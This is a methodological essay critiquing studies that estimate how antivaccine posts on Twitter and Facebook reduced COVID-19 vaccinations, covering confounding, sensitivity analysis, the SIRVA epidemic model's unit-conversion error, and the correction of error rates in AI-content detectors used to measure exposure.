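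The size of the problem depends on how strongly misinformation and the errors are each correlated over time. Suppose that the correlation from one day to the next is 0.8 for misinformation and 0.3 for the errors, and that both correlations fade steadily over longer gaps. For a single lag, the true variance of the coefficient is then (1 + 0.24)/(1 − 0.24), or 1.6, times what shuffling implies. An apparent p-value of 0.05 would become about 0.12, and an apparent 0.001 would become 0.01. The state result is fragile by this standard, but the county result would remain significant.

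Events that affect many places on the same day are a bigger threat to the county result. In mid-March 2021, several European countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine over reports of blood clots. Americans everywhere could read about it, tweet about it and report more worry in a survey a few days later. The equations have no time effects, so hundreds of counties' reactions to one event count as independent evidence. Shuffling removes this common movement too. If misinformation and the errors each had a correlation of only 0.1 between counties, the true variance of the estimate with 500 counties would be 1 + 499 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 6, times the apparent variance. An apparent p-value of 0.001 would then be about 0.18. With 50 states, the factor would be only 1.5, which could help explain why the county result looks so much stronger.

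Better substitutes for the shuffled data would keep these patterns. One option is to shift every region's misinformation series by the same number of days, wrapping the end round to the beginning. This preserves persistence and shared movements, but 81 days of data allow only 80 different shifts, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.01. Another option is to pair Ohio's hesitancy with Georgia's misinformation on the same dates. If Georgia's tweets forecast Ohio's hesitancy as well as Ohio's own tweets do, national news is the likely reason.

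The best-known shock of the campaign came after Pierri and colleagues' data end. On 13 April, US regulators recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of a rare type of blood clot, and they lifted it on 23 April. Lyu and colleagues' data begin on 19 April, during the pause. The pause led to online discussion and cancelled appointments at the same time. In a panel covering those weeks, time effects remove the average drop in doses, but not the extra drop in states that relied more on this vaccine. A researcher can leave out the affected weeks, or let the effect of the pause vary with each state's earlier use of the vaccine.

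### Controls that vaccination itself changes

Adding a control can make an estimate less accurate. For example, vaccination reduces COVID-19 cases and deaths, so comparing places with equal numbers of cases can distort the estimated relation between misinformation and vaccination.

Suppose that exposure to false claims has no effect on vaccination, but that people who see them go out more when they are ill. In an invented set of counties,

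cases per 1,000 = 200 + 10 × exposure − 2 × percentage vaccinated

A county with an exposure of 2 and a vaccination rate of 60% has 100 cases per 1,000. So does a county with an exposure of 4 and a vaccination rate of 70%, because the extra vaccinations offset the extra infections. Among counties with 100 cases per 1,000, each unit of exposure is therefore associated with a vaccination rate five percentage points higher. If false claims reduced vaccination, this bias could hide the effect.

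Dong and colleagues control for cumulative cases up to 15 December 2021, a year into the vaccination campaign. They interpret the association between cases and vaccination as a sign that people in hard-hit counties took the disease more seriously. That is plausible, and it would make cases a confounder as well as a consequence of vaccination. However, cases had no significant association with vaccination in the model with the Twitter measure, so the distortion may be small in that model. Pierri and colleagues control for deaths only up to late March, when vaccination had had less time to affect them. It had more time to affect the daily cases and deaths during the spring that Lyu and colleagues control for. The simplest remedy is to use cases and deaths from before 14 December 2020, which could influence people's decisions about vaccination but cannot result from them.

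### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

No list of controls is complete, but a researcher can calculate how much an omitted variable would have to explain to overturn a result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, developed a method that needs only the figures in an ordinary regression table. Cinelli, Ferwerda and Hazlett, in *sensemakr*, a guide to the software, give the formula for the largest bias:

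bias = √(U × M / (1 − M)) × standard error × √df

*M* is the share of the remaining variance in misinformation that the hidden confounder explains once the model accounts for the controls. *U* is the share of the remaining variance in uptake that it explains once the model accounts for both the controls and misinformation. The degrees of freedom, df, are the number of rows minus the number of estimated coefficients, here 50 − 10 = 40.

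The **robustness value** is the strength at which the bias would equal the whole estimate if *U* and *M* were the same:

robustness value = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √df

For the published state result, *t* is 3,518/1,277 = 2.75 and *f* is 0.436, so the robustness value is 0.35. The critical value of *t* at the 5% level, divided by √(df − 1), is 2.02/√39 = 0.324. Subtracting this from *f* leaves 0.112, which gives a robustness value of 0.11 for losing significance at that level.

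| State regression | df | Needed to erase the estimate | Needed to erase its significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote share as the only control | 47 | 33% | 10% |
| Vote share and seven other controls | 40 | 35% | 11% |

Vote share is a natural benchmark for judging whether 35% is more than a real confounder might explain. In the smaller regression, it explains about 12% of the variance in misinformation and about 28% of the variance in uptake that misinformation leaves unexplained. By Cinelli and colleagues' formula, a second confounder of the same strength, unrelated to vote share, could shrink the coefficient from −3,445 to about −980, with a standard error of about 930. The estimate would still be negative but no longer significant.

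So one more variable as important as party politics would be enough to undermine the result. That variable could be distrust of doctors, or how easily people could get an appointment in March. A hidden confounder could also make the estimate smaller than the true effect. Calculations like these still require researchers to judge what might be missing. They can avoid that judgement only if something outside the system changes exposure, as in an experiment.

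### Patterns across places and patterns among people

Even a sound relation between states need not hold for the people in them. This is the ecological problem. The following invented example has two states with 100 residents each:

| State | Residents | Number | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Saw false claims | 20 | 16 (80%) |
| A | Did not | 80 | 56 (70%) |
| B | Saw false claims | 60 | 36 (60%) |
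| B | Did not | 40 | 20 (50%) |

State B has three times as many exposed residents as state A and a lower vaccination rate, 56% compared with 72%. Yet in both states, people who saw false claims were ten percentage points more likely to get vaccinated than people who didn't. This could happen if heavy users of social media also saw more appeals to get vaccinated, while vaccination was lower throughout state B for some other reason.

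Pierri and colleagues reply that their findings are consistent across states and counties, and that controlled experiments on individuals support the same conclusion. The first reply is weak because counties are also groups of people, so the same problem can arise there. The second is better, although those experiments measured intentions rather than behaviour.

They also argue that group-level relations matter in their own right because people influence each other. A Twitter user who believes a false claim may persuade a grandmother who has never used Twitter to skip her vaccine appointment. A comparison of exposed and unexposed individuals would count her as unexposed and miss the harm, whereas state figures would include it. State data therefore suit questions about the total effect on a state, if researchers can deal with confounding, but they are a poor guide to how a post affects its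 reader.

Individual data can look quite different. In *Social Media and the Evolution of Vaccine Preferences During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Maris, Dorner and colleagues (2025) surveyed the same 257 New Zealanders three times between August 2020 and April 2021. In each wave, respondents made six choices between hypothetical vaccines and no vaccine. The researchers classed those who always chose a vaccine as provaccine, those who never did as resistant and the rest as hesitant.

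Social-media use had either a positive association with these choices or no significant association. Between the first two waves, hesitant Facebook users were 23 percentage points more likely than hesitant non-users to become provaccine, but this comparison included only 53 people, and its 95% interval runs from about 1 to 45 points. Over the same period, provaccine Twitter users were 16 points less likely than non-users to become less favourable. Between the second and third waves, there was no significant association among the hesitant.

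These results do not refute Pierri and colleagues. The survey measured how often people used each platform but not what they saw there, and it did so only in the last wave. The choices were hypothetical, New Zealanders had unusually high trust in their government at the time, and people with conspiracy beliefs may have avoided a university survey. Maris and colleagues also cite a US panel study that linked social-media use to more resistance. Still, their own study shows why it is risky to infer that people on social media vaccinate less from the finding that states with more misinformation vaccinate less. The hesitant group also shrank as people moved towards both extremes, and a national average could hide this change.

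### Checks to run before claiming an effect

A useful first check adds future exposure to the regression, since next month's tweets cannot affect this week's vaccinations. In a weekly panel with state and time effects, the equation could be

uptake(s,t) = a(s) + d(t) + b × exposure(s,t−2) + g × exposure(s,t+4) + error(s,t)

The regression of vaccine uptake should include both exposure to false claims two weeks earlier, with coefficient *b*, and exposure four weeks later, with coefficient *g*, because the two will be correlated. If false claims reduce uptake, *b* should be negative and *g* close to zero. If *g* is as large as *b*, either something else affects both exposure and uptake or low uptake leads to more posting. An imprecise estimate of *g* proves little, so the researcher should report its confidence interval as well as its p-value.

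The same idea works for a cross-section. Bryden told Hendrix that his team had collected nearly 18 months of tweets by mid-2022, so a researcher could replace the tweets from January to March 2021 with tweets from autumn 2021. If the autumn tweets predict March doses equally well, the original coefficient probably reflects a lasting difference between states.

Another check is to keep the exposure but replace the outcome with one the tweets cannot have affected. The measles vaccination rates that Dong and colleagues used suit this check because they date from 2019. If COVID-19 misinformation in 2021 is associated with lower measles vaccination two years earlier, with the same controls, the regression is picking up a reluctance to vaccinate that predates the tweets. Both teams have published their county data, apart from the television ratings, so this test would be easy to run.

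The delay between exposure and effect should also be plausible. Hesitancy may change within days, but a decision against vaccination might not lower dose counts until a week or more later, when the missed appointment would have taken place. If the counts include second doses, part of any effect would appear three or four weeks after that. Researchers should choose the lags before seeing the results and report all of them, because one of six or eight lags may well be significant by chance.

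A useful check here too is to leave out each state in turn, starting with Wyoming, which had the most misinformation and the most hesitancy. In Pierri and colleagues' tables, taking the logarithm of misinformation, which reduces the influence of extreme values, lowers the *t* statistic for uptake from 2.75 to 2.41. The result remains significant, but weighting states by their number of located users would be another useful check.

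## Turning a coefficient into a number of people

Few readers can judge a coefficient of 3,518 fewer daily doses per million residents for each percentage point of misinformation, so researchers often convert such results into a count of people. The conversion is a multiplication:

people = effect per unit of exposure × exposure × population

If the effect is a daily rate, we also multiply the product by the number of days. The coefficient above comes from Pierri and colleagues' state regression. Suppose the average state had a quarter of a point more misinformation than the least exposed one. With 330 million residents, the loss would be 3,518 × 0.25 × 330, or about 290,000 doses a day and 53 million over six months. Pierri and colleagues were right not to make this calculation, because there is a problem with each factor.

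The effect per unit has to be causal, and the tenth false claim a person sees has to have as much effect as the first. The effect also has to hold for the whole period, but this coefficient comes from a single week in March 2021. Someone who refused then may have accepted in May, and a clinic with a waiting list would have given the refused dose to the next person.

Exposure has to be in the regression's units and compared with a baseline. If no state had zero exposure, using zero as the baseline extends the fitted line beyond the data. The population should include only people whom the effect could reach, not all 330 million residents, who include children too young for the vaccine and people who had already had it.

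### An exposure index built from retweets

Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024) carried out the whole conversion, from tweets to missed vaccinations and then to deaths. Their measure of exposure for county *i* at time *t* is

exposure(i,t) = (1 / population of i) × Σ[W(i,j) × T(j,t)] / ΣW(i,j)

Here T(j,t) is the number of antivaccine tweets from county *j* over eight days, and W(i,j) is the number of times users in county *i* retweeted COVID-related tweets from county *j*. The sums run over all source counties. If a county takes 80% of its retweets from a county that produced 600 antivaccine tweets and 20% from one that produced 100, the weighted average is 500. If it has 10,000 residents, its exposure is 0.05.

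The weights improve on counting local posts because they use evidence of whose tweets reach whom. Dividing by the receiving county's population is harder to justify. If a county of one million people retweets the same places in the same proportions, its exposure is 0.0005, a hundredth of the small county's, even though users in both may see identical feeds. The index therefore partly measures how small a county is, and small counties also tend to differ from large ones in politics and distance to a clinic.

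### An epidemic model with unwilling people in it

A standard epidemic model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people and describes how they move between the groups. The version that Bollenbacher and colleagues built, called SIRVA, adds vaccinated people and splits the susceptible into those willing and unwilling to be vaccinated. If *S* is the number of susceptible people and α the share of them who are unwilling, then

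vaccinations per day = ν × S × (1 − α)

daily change in α = (γp + γe × exposure) × (1 − α)

Willing people get vaccinated at a rate ν. They become unwilling at a rate γp for reasons unrelated to the tweets, and at a rate γe per unit of exposure. With γe at 0.21, an exposure of 0.01 would turn 0.21% of willing people against vaccination every day.

Each county has its own starting value of α, but all counties share the other parameters. The vaccination rate ν can change every six weeks, to allow for national supply. The team fitted the model to 400 randomly chosen counties on 24 dates between February and August 2021. They used a Bayesian method that draws many sets of parameter values, favouring those that fit the data and the prior assumptions. They estimated γe at 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.26.

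Nobody recorded α, so the model estimates it mostly from how slowly a county vaccinates. But slow vaccination could mean either that few people are willing or that ν is low. The team explain in the revised paper that they needed a tighter prior on ν to separate it from γe, so the estimate of γe depends partly on that prior.

### Do the checks support the causal claim?

The team argue that exposure to antivaccine tweets raises α, and that a higher α reduces vaccinations at the next step. Hesitant people may also seek out these tweets, so the calculation holds the previous value of α constant. They reason that anything else that lowers uptake must work through either hesitancy or vaccine availability, and they assume that availability shares no important cause with Twitter activity. They conclude that the remaining relation is causal.

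The assumption about availability is doubtful. The data begin on 6 February, when eligibility still differed between states. Because all counties share one ν, a rural county with a single pharmacy appears hesitant in the model. Its small population also gives it a high exposure index.

Hesitancy raises a similar problem because γp is also the same everywhere. If local radio or a popular pastor spread distrust faster in some counties, and people there also retweeted more from places hostile to vaccines, the model would attribute the difference to the tweets.

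The equation for α in SIRVA also has no term for the rise in the unwilling share of unvaccinated people as willing people get vaccinated. If a county starts with 100 unvaccinated people, 40 of them unwilling, and half of the willing get a dose, 70 people remain unvaccinated and the unwilling share rises from 40% to 57%, although nobody has changed their mind. In a county that starts with 20 unwilling people out of 100, the same process raises the share from 20% to 33%. SIRVA therefore counts both increases as conversion, with a conversion rate about 85% higher in the first county. If hesitant counties also have more exposure to antivaccine tweets, γe will be positive even if no tweet persuades anyone.

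One of the team's tests probably deals with much of this. They tried a version of the model in which hesitancy also spreads by word of mouth, with an extra conversion rate proportional to α. The missing term has the same form (it equals ν × α), so the extra rate should absorb most of it. They report similar results but give no figures, and they left the extra rate out of the final model for simplicity. The γe from that version would be more convincing than the published value.

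The other checks are weaker. When the team shuffled exposure among counties, the relation between exposure and hesitancy disappeared, which makes a purely national trend an unlikely explanation. But shuffling also breaks any link between exposure and a county's size, politics or clinics, so the relation would have disappeared even if one of these had produced it.

They also found no correlation between the retweet network and Meta's index of Facebook friendships between counties. The exposure index is therefore unlikely to reflect what people heard from Facebook friends in other counties, although it could still be related to causes within the county.

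Finally, SIRVA predicted left-out data better than a model with no unwilling people (a score of −169,800 against −171,600, each with a standard error of about 700). This is evidence that some people were unwilling, which was not in dispute. The team could have tested whether tweets mattered by comparing SIRVA with a version in which γe is set to zero.

### From 750,000 refusals to 14,000

The estimate first appeared in Bollenbacher's doctoral thesis, *Measuring Offline Effects of Online Social Media* (2023), and the preprint repeated it. A revision in August 2025 reduced it by a factor of about 53. The journal version, *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, published in January 2026, gives the new figure.

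| Version | γe | People who refused | 95% interval | Extra cases | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis, 2023 | 0.21 | 750,000 | 572,000 to 926,000 | 27,000 | 400 |
| Preprint, 2024 | 0.21 | 750,000 | 572,000 to 926,000 | 29,000 | 430 |
| Revision, 2025, and article, 2026 | 0.18 | 14,086 | 11,414 to 16,759 | 545 | 8 |

The drop in γe explains only a factor of 1.17, so the remaining factor of about 46 must come mainly from the conversion. Bollenbacher and colleagues thank their reviewers for finding an error. The formulas in the two versions suggest what it was, but the explanation below is a reconstruction, not the team's account.

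2024: effect = average over counties of −ν × S × γe × (1 − α)

2025: effect = average over counties of −ν × S × γe × (1 − α) / N

*N* is the county's population. Since *S* is a number of people, the 2024 formula gives a head count, 757 fewer vaccinations a day per unit of exposure. The preprint multiplied this same number by each county's exposure and divided the result by that county's population. This assumes that a county of 10,000 people loses as many vaccinations per unit of exposure as Los Angeles does.

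If one unit of exposure prevents one vaccination per 1,000 residents, it prevents 1,000 vaccinations in a county of 1,000,000 people and 10 in a county of 10,000, an average of 505 per county. Dividing 505 by each county's population gives 0.5 per 1,000 in the large county and 50.5 per 1,000 in the small one. These rates average 25.5 per 1,000, about 25 times the true effect.

The published formulas weight counties by population, which changes the size of the error. The exposure index also changes it, because the index is 100 times as high in the small county as in the large one if users in both retweet accounts from the same places.

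| How the counties are averaged | Exposure | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | Equal | 25 times |
| By population | Equal | 2 times |
| By population | 100 times as high in the small county | 50 times |

The last row is closest to what the preprint did. Its result is close to the real factor of 46 partly by luck, because the study had many counties of all sizes, but it shows that the suspected fault is large enough to explain the change.

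A calculation for a single county would have exposed the problem. In the small county with an exposure of 0.05, the preprint's method gives 757 × 0.05, or about 38 missed vaccinations a day. Over the 192 days used in the conversion, that is about 7,300 people, nearly three quarters of the residents. The national total was not obviously wrong, because it amounted to one missed vaccination for every three antivaccine tweets in the dataset, which is conceivable if each tweet had hundreds of readers.

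The figures for cases and deaths have a smaller inconsistency. The team multiply the number of refusals by an unvaccinated person's risk of infection over the period, 3.87%, which gives 29,000 cases for 750,000 people. They then say that vaccination would have prevented about 93% of these cases. The thesis counts only that 93% and reports 27,000, but the preprint reports all 29,000. The article's figure of 545 cases is also the full 3.87% of 14,086, and counting only the preventable cases would give 507.

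### Is 14,000 now too low?

Bollenbacher and colleagues also estimated the total by running the fitted model with exposure set to zero in every county and comparing the result with the real data. This gave 980,000 missed vaccinations, which seemed to confirm the preprint's estimate of 750,000. The 2025 revision still calls the 980,000 figure "compatible" with the main estimate, although that figure is now 70 times larger.

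The gap probably arises because the formula counts only what happens at the next time step. Suppose 1% of willing people get vaccinated each day, and tweets turn 1,000 willing people against vaccination on 1 March. The formula counts only the ten vaccinations lost the next day. But the 1,000 people stay unwilling, and the simulation also counts the later losses, which bring the total to about 630 within 100 days.

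If conversions are spread evenly over 192 days, the full count is about 56 times the next-day count at a vaccination rate of 1% a day, and 71 times at 0.5%. The difference between the two counts would be enough to explain the actual 70-fold gap. If so, the agreement in 2024 was a coincidence, because one error made the estimate far too large and leaving out the later days made it far too small.

The code published with *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths* runs the simulation in one notebook and calculates the final effect in another, so a mistake in the averaging may not have affected both. The figure of 980,000 is also the same in the thesis, the preprint and the revision, which suggests that the team did not rerun the simulation after γe fell. Scaling 980,000 down in proportion to γe gives about 840,000.

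If the model is right, the number of people still unvaccinated in August because of antivaccine tweets is probably much closer to 840,000 than to 14,000. However, the doubts about γe are a reason to question the model. Anyone who cites the published 14,000 should at least avoid presenting it as the six-month total until the team have explained the gap.

### From headlines to Facebook users

Researchers can also take the effect per exposure from an experiment, which removes the confounding between places. Loomba and colleagues (2021) ran a survey experiment in September 2020. Compared with accurate information, misinformation lowered the share of respondents who said they would definitely accept a COVID-19 vaccine by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

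The experiment measured an effect under forced exposure, so estimating a number of people also requires a measure of how much exposure there was outside the survey. Multiplying 6.4% by the roughly 258 million American adults gives 16.5 million lost vaccinations, but this assumes that every adult saw the same posts and would otherwise have seen accurate information.

Allen, Watts and Rand (2024), in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, had that measure. Their two experiments had 18,725 participants in all. In the first, as VaccineNation's *study investigates facebook vaccine misinformation* describes, 8,603 Americans saw either one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked or a neutral post, and then answered questions about their willingness to take a COVID-19 vaccine. The team used crowdsourced ratings and machine learning to extend the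 measured effects to thousands of other links, and weighted the predictions by views:

change in intention per user = Σ(predicted effect of a link × its views) / number of users

Flagged links had 8.7 million views, only 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views in the data that MIT Sloan describes. That is one view for every 27 of the roughly 233 million American users. The predicted fall of 0.05 points per user for flagged misinformation therefore implies a fall of about 1.3 points per view.

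If each view of unflagged sceptical content had an effect of one point, it would take about 530 million views to produce the predicted fall of 2.28 points. This fits the "hundreds of millions" of views that CIDRAP reports.

The calculation also assumes that a headline has the same effect on Facebook as in the survey. Survey participants read the headline because the survey presents it, whereas Facebook users may only glance at it while scrolling. The people who saw sceptical stories on Facebook may also already have been more sceptical than the participants, so their intention to vaccinate would have had less room to fall.

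Adding up views also assumes that repeated exposure has the same effect each time. If a tenth of users saw all the unflagged sceptical content, their intention would have to fall by almost 23 points on average to produce a fall of 2.28 points over all users. Some people saw dozens of such stories, and later stories cannot dissuade someone who has already decided against the vaccine, so the true total could be smaller than the sum. It could also be larger if repetition makes a claim more believable, or if readers pass their worries on to people who never saw the story.

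Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that Allen used a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation to convert intentions into a number of people, and got about 3 million. Because 2.28% of 233 million is 5.3 million, the calculation seems to assume that somewhat more than half of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations. The estimate depends on that ratio as much as on any other factor, and an experiment that ends with a survey question cannot measure it.

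### Why the totals cannot be compared

Dividing the 3 million for Facebook by an estimate for Twitter does not isolate the effect of the platform, because the studies differ in almost everything else. The ratio also depends on which Twitter estimate is used. It is about 200 with the 14,000 and about three with the 980,000 from the simulation.

| | Bollenbacher and colleagues | Allen and colleagues | Loomba and colleagues |
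|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Tweets a classifier labels antivaccine | Links to flagged or sceptical stories | Selected false posts |
| Source of the effect | Differences between counties over time | Experiments, extended by prediction | One experiment |
| Exposure | Index from retweets | View counts | Set by the researchers |
| Compared with | No antivaccine tweets | A neutral post | Accurate information |
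| Outcome | Recorded vaccinations | Stated intention | Stated intention |

A difference in content alone could change the estimated number of people. Bollenbacher and colleagues labelled a tweet antivaccine if it called the vaccines bad, ineffective or harmful without specific evidence. An accurate report of a death after vaccination might not meet that definition, but such reports account for much of the effect that Allen and colleagues estimate.

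The totals also overlap. A person who read a frightening story on Facebook and a hostile tweet about it might have got vaccinated if either had been missing. Both studies could then count that person, so adding their totals would overstate the number of people who missed a vaccination. The sum would also omit people persuaded only by the two platforms together.

### What the interval leaves out

The preprint's interval of 572,000 to 926,000 is almost exactly the interval for γe converted into a number of people: 750,000 × 0.16/0.21 is 571,000, and 750,000 × 0.26/0.21 is 929,000. The calculation treats nearly everything else as known, including the exposure index, the classifier's labels and the form of the equations, so the estimate could be wrong by more than the interval suggests. The calculation also applies the average effect to the whole country, although the data omit Texas and most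 counties elsewhere.

A 95% interval describes the uncertainty that remains if the model and the calculations are correct. The revised estimate of 14,086 is about a fortieth of the old interval's lower end. More tweets or more counties would have narrowed the old interval without bringing it closer to the new estimate.

Researchers can look for such errors by writing the units beside every term, since an effect in people per day and an effect in people per resident per day cannot both fit the same formula. They can also run the entire code on artificial data with a known number of missed vaccinations, spread over counties of very different sizes. If the artificial tweets prevented 10,000 vaccinations and the code returns 500,000, the conversion is wrong.

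Artificial data generated from the same model will not reveal modelling errors, because the data will contain the same errors. Assessing their effect in SIRVA would mean repeating the estimate with an exposure index that does not depend on county size, with local differences in ν and γp, and with the missing term for α. The range of the resulting totals would show the uncertainty better than the interval from any single version.

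## Measuring exposure to AI-produced content

The domain lists and classifiers used in the vaccine studies cannot show whether a person or a model wrote a tweet, so a study of AI-produced content needs other evidence of origin. Researchers can get it from detectors, other users' notes, platform labels, or AI companies that have caught someone misusing their models. All four give evidence of a post's origin, but none measures how many people in a state saw it.

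### Text detectors and their errors

A text detector looks for statistical signs that a language model wrote a text. Some detectors are classifiers trained on examples labelled "human" or "AI". Others need no labelled examples and instead use a language model to measure how predictable the text's words are, since generated text tends to be more predictable than human writing.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, used two detectors, Binoculars, which measures how predictable a text is, and an open version of the classifier Pangram. On a benchmark of fully AI-generated text, each detected about 72% of the English text. Outside English, Pangram detected only 36% and Binoculars 15%.

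The team set Pangram's threshold so that it would flag 1% of human-written benchmark texts. They then ran it on web pages collected before 2022, when hardly any online text was AI-generated, so nearly every flag was a mistake. It flagged 4.5% of the English pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language, perhaps because of website templates. Pangram 4, a commercial version priced by the word, flagged only 2 of 20,100 such pages. Anyone with a collection of old posts can run the same check on their own detector.

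### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A detector flags some AI-produced posts and, by mistake, some human ones:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Specificity is the share of human-made posts that the detector leaves unflagged. Solving for the true share gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

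If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98 flags 10.8% of posts, the true share of AI-produced posts is (0.108 − 0.02)/0.88, or 10%. Correctly flagged posts make up 9% of all posts, and false alarms make up the other 1.8%.

The correction is only as accurate as the two error rates it uses. Testing a detector on texts that resemble its training data overstates its sensitivity. Visokay and colleagues calculate that including such texts in the test would have raised Pangram's measured sensitivity from 0.725 to 0.899 and lowered their estimate of AI text on the web by about a fifth.

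Error rates measured on one set of posts may also not hold for another. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to classify 104,562 images from US candidates, and it flagged 6.1% as AI-generated. They had first tested it on 340 images labelled by other researchers, half of them AI-generated. It missed about 56 of the 170 AI images and wrongly flagged about 18 of the 170 real ones, which implies a sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.90. Correcting the 6.1% for these errors gives an AI share of about −8%, which is impossible.

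A negative share is impossible, so the model must have raised false alarms less often on campaign images than on the test images. Some of the test labels may also have been wrong, since another model produced them. If the sensitivity of 0.67 is right, the true share could be anywhere from zero, if every flag was a false alarm, to about 9%, if none was. Checking a few hundred campaign images by hand would narrow this range far more than adding another hundred thousand unchecked ones.

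### How much AI-produced content is there?

Researchers have based their estimates on different sources and counted different things. In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) searched comments in 51 Reddit communities with Fast-DetectGPT, another detector based on predictability. In *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026) collected articles by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that mentioned a possible role for AI.

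| Study | Material | Result | Corrected for detector errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| La Cava and colleagues | Reddit comments, 2022–2024 | At most 8.5% in any community and month | No |
| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages, August 2026 | About 24% (95% interval 22.9% to 24.4%) | Yes |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues | US candidates' websites, X posts and emails, 2023–2025 | 7.6% of texts, 6.1% of images | No |
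| Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues | UK fact checks, January 2025 to March 2026 | 112 items | Not a share |

The Reddit figure could be too low or too high. La Cava and colleagues counted a comment only if the detector gave at least a 99% probability that a machine wrote it, and lowering this threshold to 95% doubled their estimate. But the 8.5% peak comes from r/teenagers in February 2023, and the detector had already flagged some comments there before ChatGPT existed. The team found these early comments repetitive and badly punctuated, and attributes them to primitive text generators. It seems at least as likely that teenagers typed the same line over and over, in which case the peak includes false positives.

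The web estimate uses 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026 and a statistical model that estimates the detectors' errors along with the share of AI text. It includes pages that AI edited as well as those it wrote, so it is not limited to content made wholly or mainly by AI. It also measures the share of pages, not how much people read them. The share was 11.6% on the sites with the most important incoming links, which probably have more readers than most, and 27.5% on the least connected sites.

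The UK collection contains cases that fact-checkers came across, so it can't be used to estimate what share of content is AI-produced. It is also often uncertain whether AI was involved. Fact-checkers said unequivocally that it was in 33 of the 112 cases and called it almost certain in another 13.

The Reddit, web and campaign figures are not specific to vaccines. AI text was about five times as common on .com pages (29.5%) as on .gov pages (5.8%), so a general figure would be little better than a guess for vaccine posts. A vaccine study would have to draw its own random sample of posts and measure the detector's errors on that sample.

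### Community Notes and other crowds

X's Community Notes system lets users write notes on posts they consider misleading. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) collected notes written between January 2021 and January 2026 on about 66,000 images and 86,000 videos. Using keywords and an AI model, they classed 16.3% of the images and 12.8% of the videos as AI-generated. Most of the rest were real pictures with a false caption. In a manual check, the labels for AI-generated items were right 91% of the time for images and 87% for videos.

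People who write notes can use evidence that a detector lacks, such as a satellite photo showing that a building does not exist. But they write about posts that seem misleading, so an AI-written post that discourages vaccination with accurate facts may never get a note, and a false one may go unchallenged. The dataset also leaves out posts that X or their authors had removed.

AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of noted posts with the most engagement as among noted posts in general. These images may spread further, or users may tend to notice them only after they have spread, in which case many unpopular AI images never received a note. A researcher who used noted posts to measure exposure would also have to allow for changes in the number of people writing notes.

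A growing number of accusations of AI use is poor evidence that there is more AI content, because crowds also become more suspicious over time. On the Reddit community r/RealOrAI, some users post pictures or videos whose origin they know and ask others to guess. In Elmas (2026), *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, the crowd was right about 72.3% of 285 such posts. It mistook 24 of the 119 AI-generated items for real and 55 of the 166 real items for AI. Over the year, the odds that it would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month.

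### Detectors that get worse with time

Chrysidis and colleagues also used the noted images to test six image detectors, three specialised programs and three general-purpose AI models. The test set contained 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 and as many real but miscaptioned ones from the same years. The table shows four of the six detectors.

| Detector | Sensitivity, early 2023 | Sensitivity, late 2025 | Real images flagged, 2023–2025 |
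|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 75% | 39% | 31% |
| BFree | 71% | 42% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 62% | 31% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61% | 46% | 21% |

The detectors were the same throughout, but the images became more realistic. Part of the decline for the general-purpose models may instead have occurred because their training data included some of the older images. The share of real images flagged by mistake stayed roughly stable.

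With errors this large, small mistakes in the assumed error rates can greatly distort the Rogan-Gladen correction. If 10% of images are AI-generated, RINE would flag 31.4% of all images at its late-2025 sensitivity and overall false-positive rate, and nearly nine tenths of those flags would be wrong. Assuming a false-positive rate one percentage point too low would then raise the estimated share of AI-generated images from 10% to 19%.

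Even a much better detector can produce a false trend. If AI produces a constant 10% of posts and specificity stays at 0.98, a fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.6 lowers the flagged share from 10.8% to 7.8%. Correcting the later figure with the old sensitivity gives 6.6%, which is even further from the true 10%.

### When do time effects absorb the change?

Time effects would completely remove this false decline if every state had the same true share. But a fall in sensitivity lowers the flagged share most in states where the true share is highest. In the following example, the true share stays at 5% in state A and 20% in state B.

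| State | True share | Flagged at sensitivity 0.9 | Flagged at sensitivity 0.6 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 6.4% | 4.9% | −1.5 points |
| B | 20% | 19.6% | 13.6% | −6.0 points |

After the regression removes state and time effects, the two changes still differ by 4.5 points, so exposure in B seems to have fallen relative to A. If B also opens new clinics and its uptake rises by two doses per 1,000 residents relative to A's, the regression gives a coefficient of 2/(−4.5), or about −0.44 doses per 1,000 residents for each percentage point of AI-produced content, even though actual exposure was constant and had no effect. If B had closed clinics and its uptake had fallen relative to A's, the coefficient would have been positive.

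If specificity is known and stable, subtracting the false-positive rate from the flagged shares is a partial remedy. With a rate of 2%, this leaves 4.4% and then 2.9% in A, and 17.6% and then 11.6% in B. Both fall by 34%, so their logarithms fall by the same amount and time effects absorb the entire change. The coefficient then describes proportional differences in exposure. This doesn't work in states with few posts, where the flagged share will sometimes be below 2% by chance, and the subtraction then gives a negative number, which has no logarithm.

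State fixed effects remove differences in the detector's sensitivity between states only if those differences are constant over time. These differences may change if people in one state adopt a new image generator earlier than people elsewhere, or begin to post more in languages the detector handles badly.

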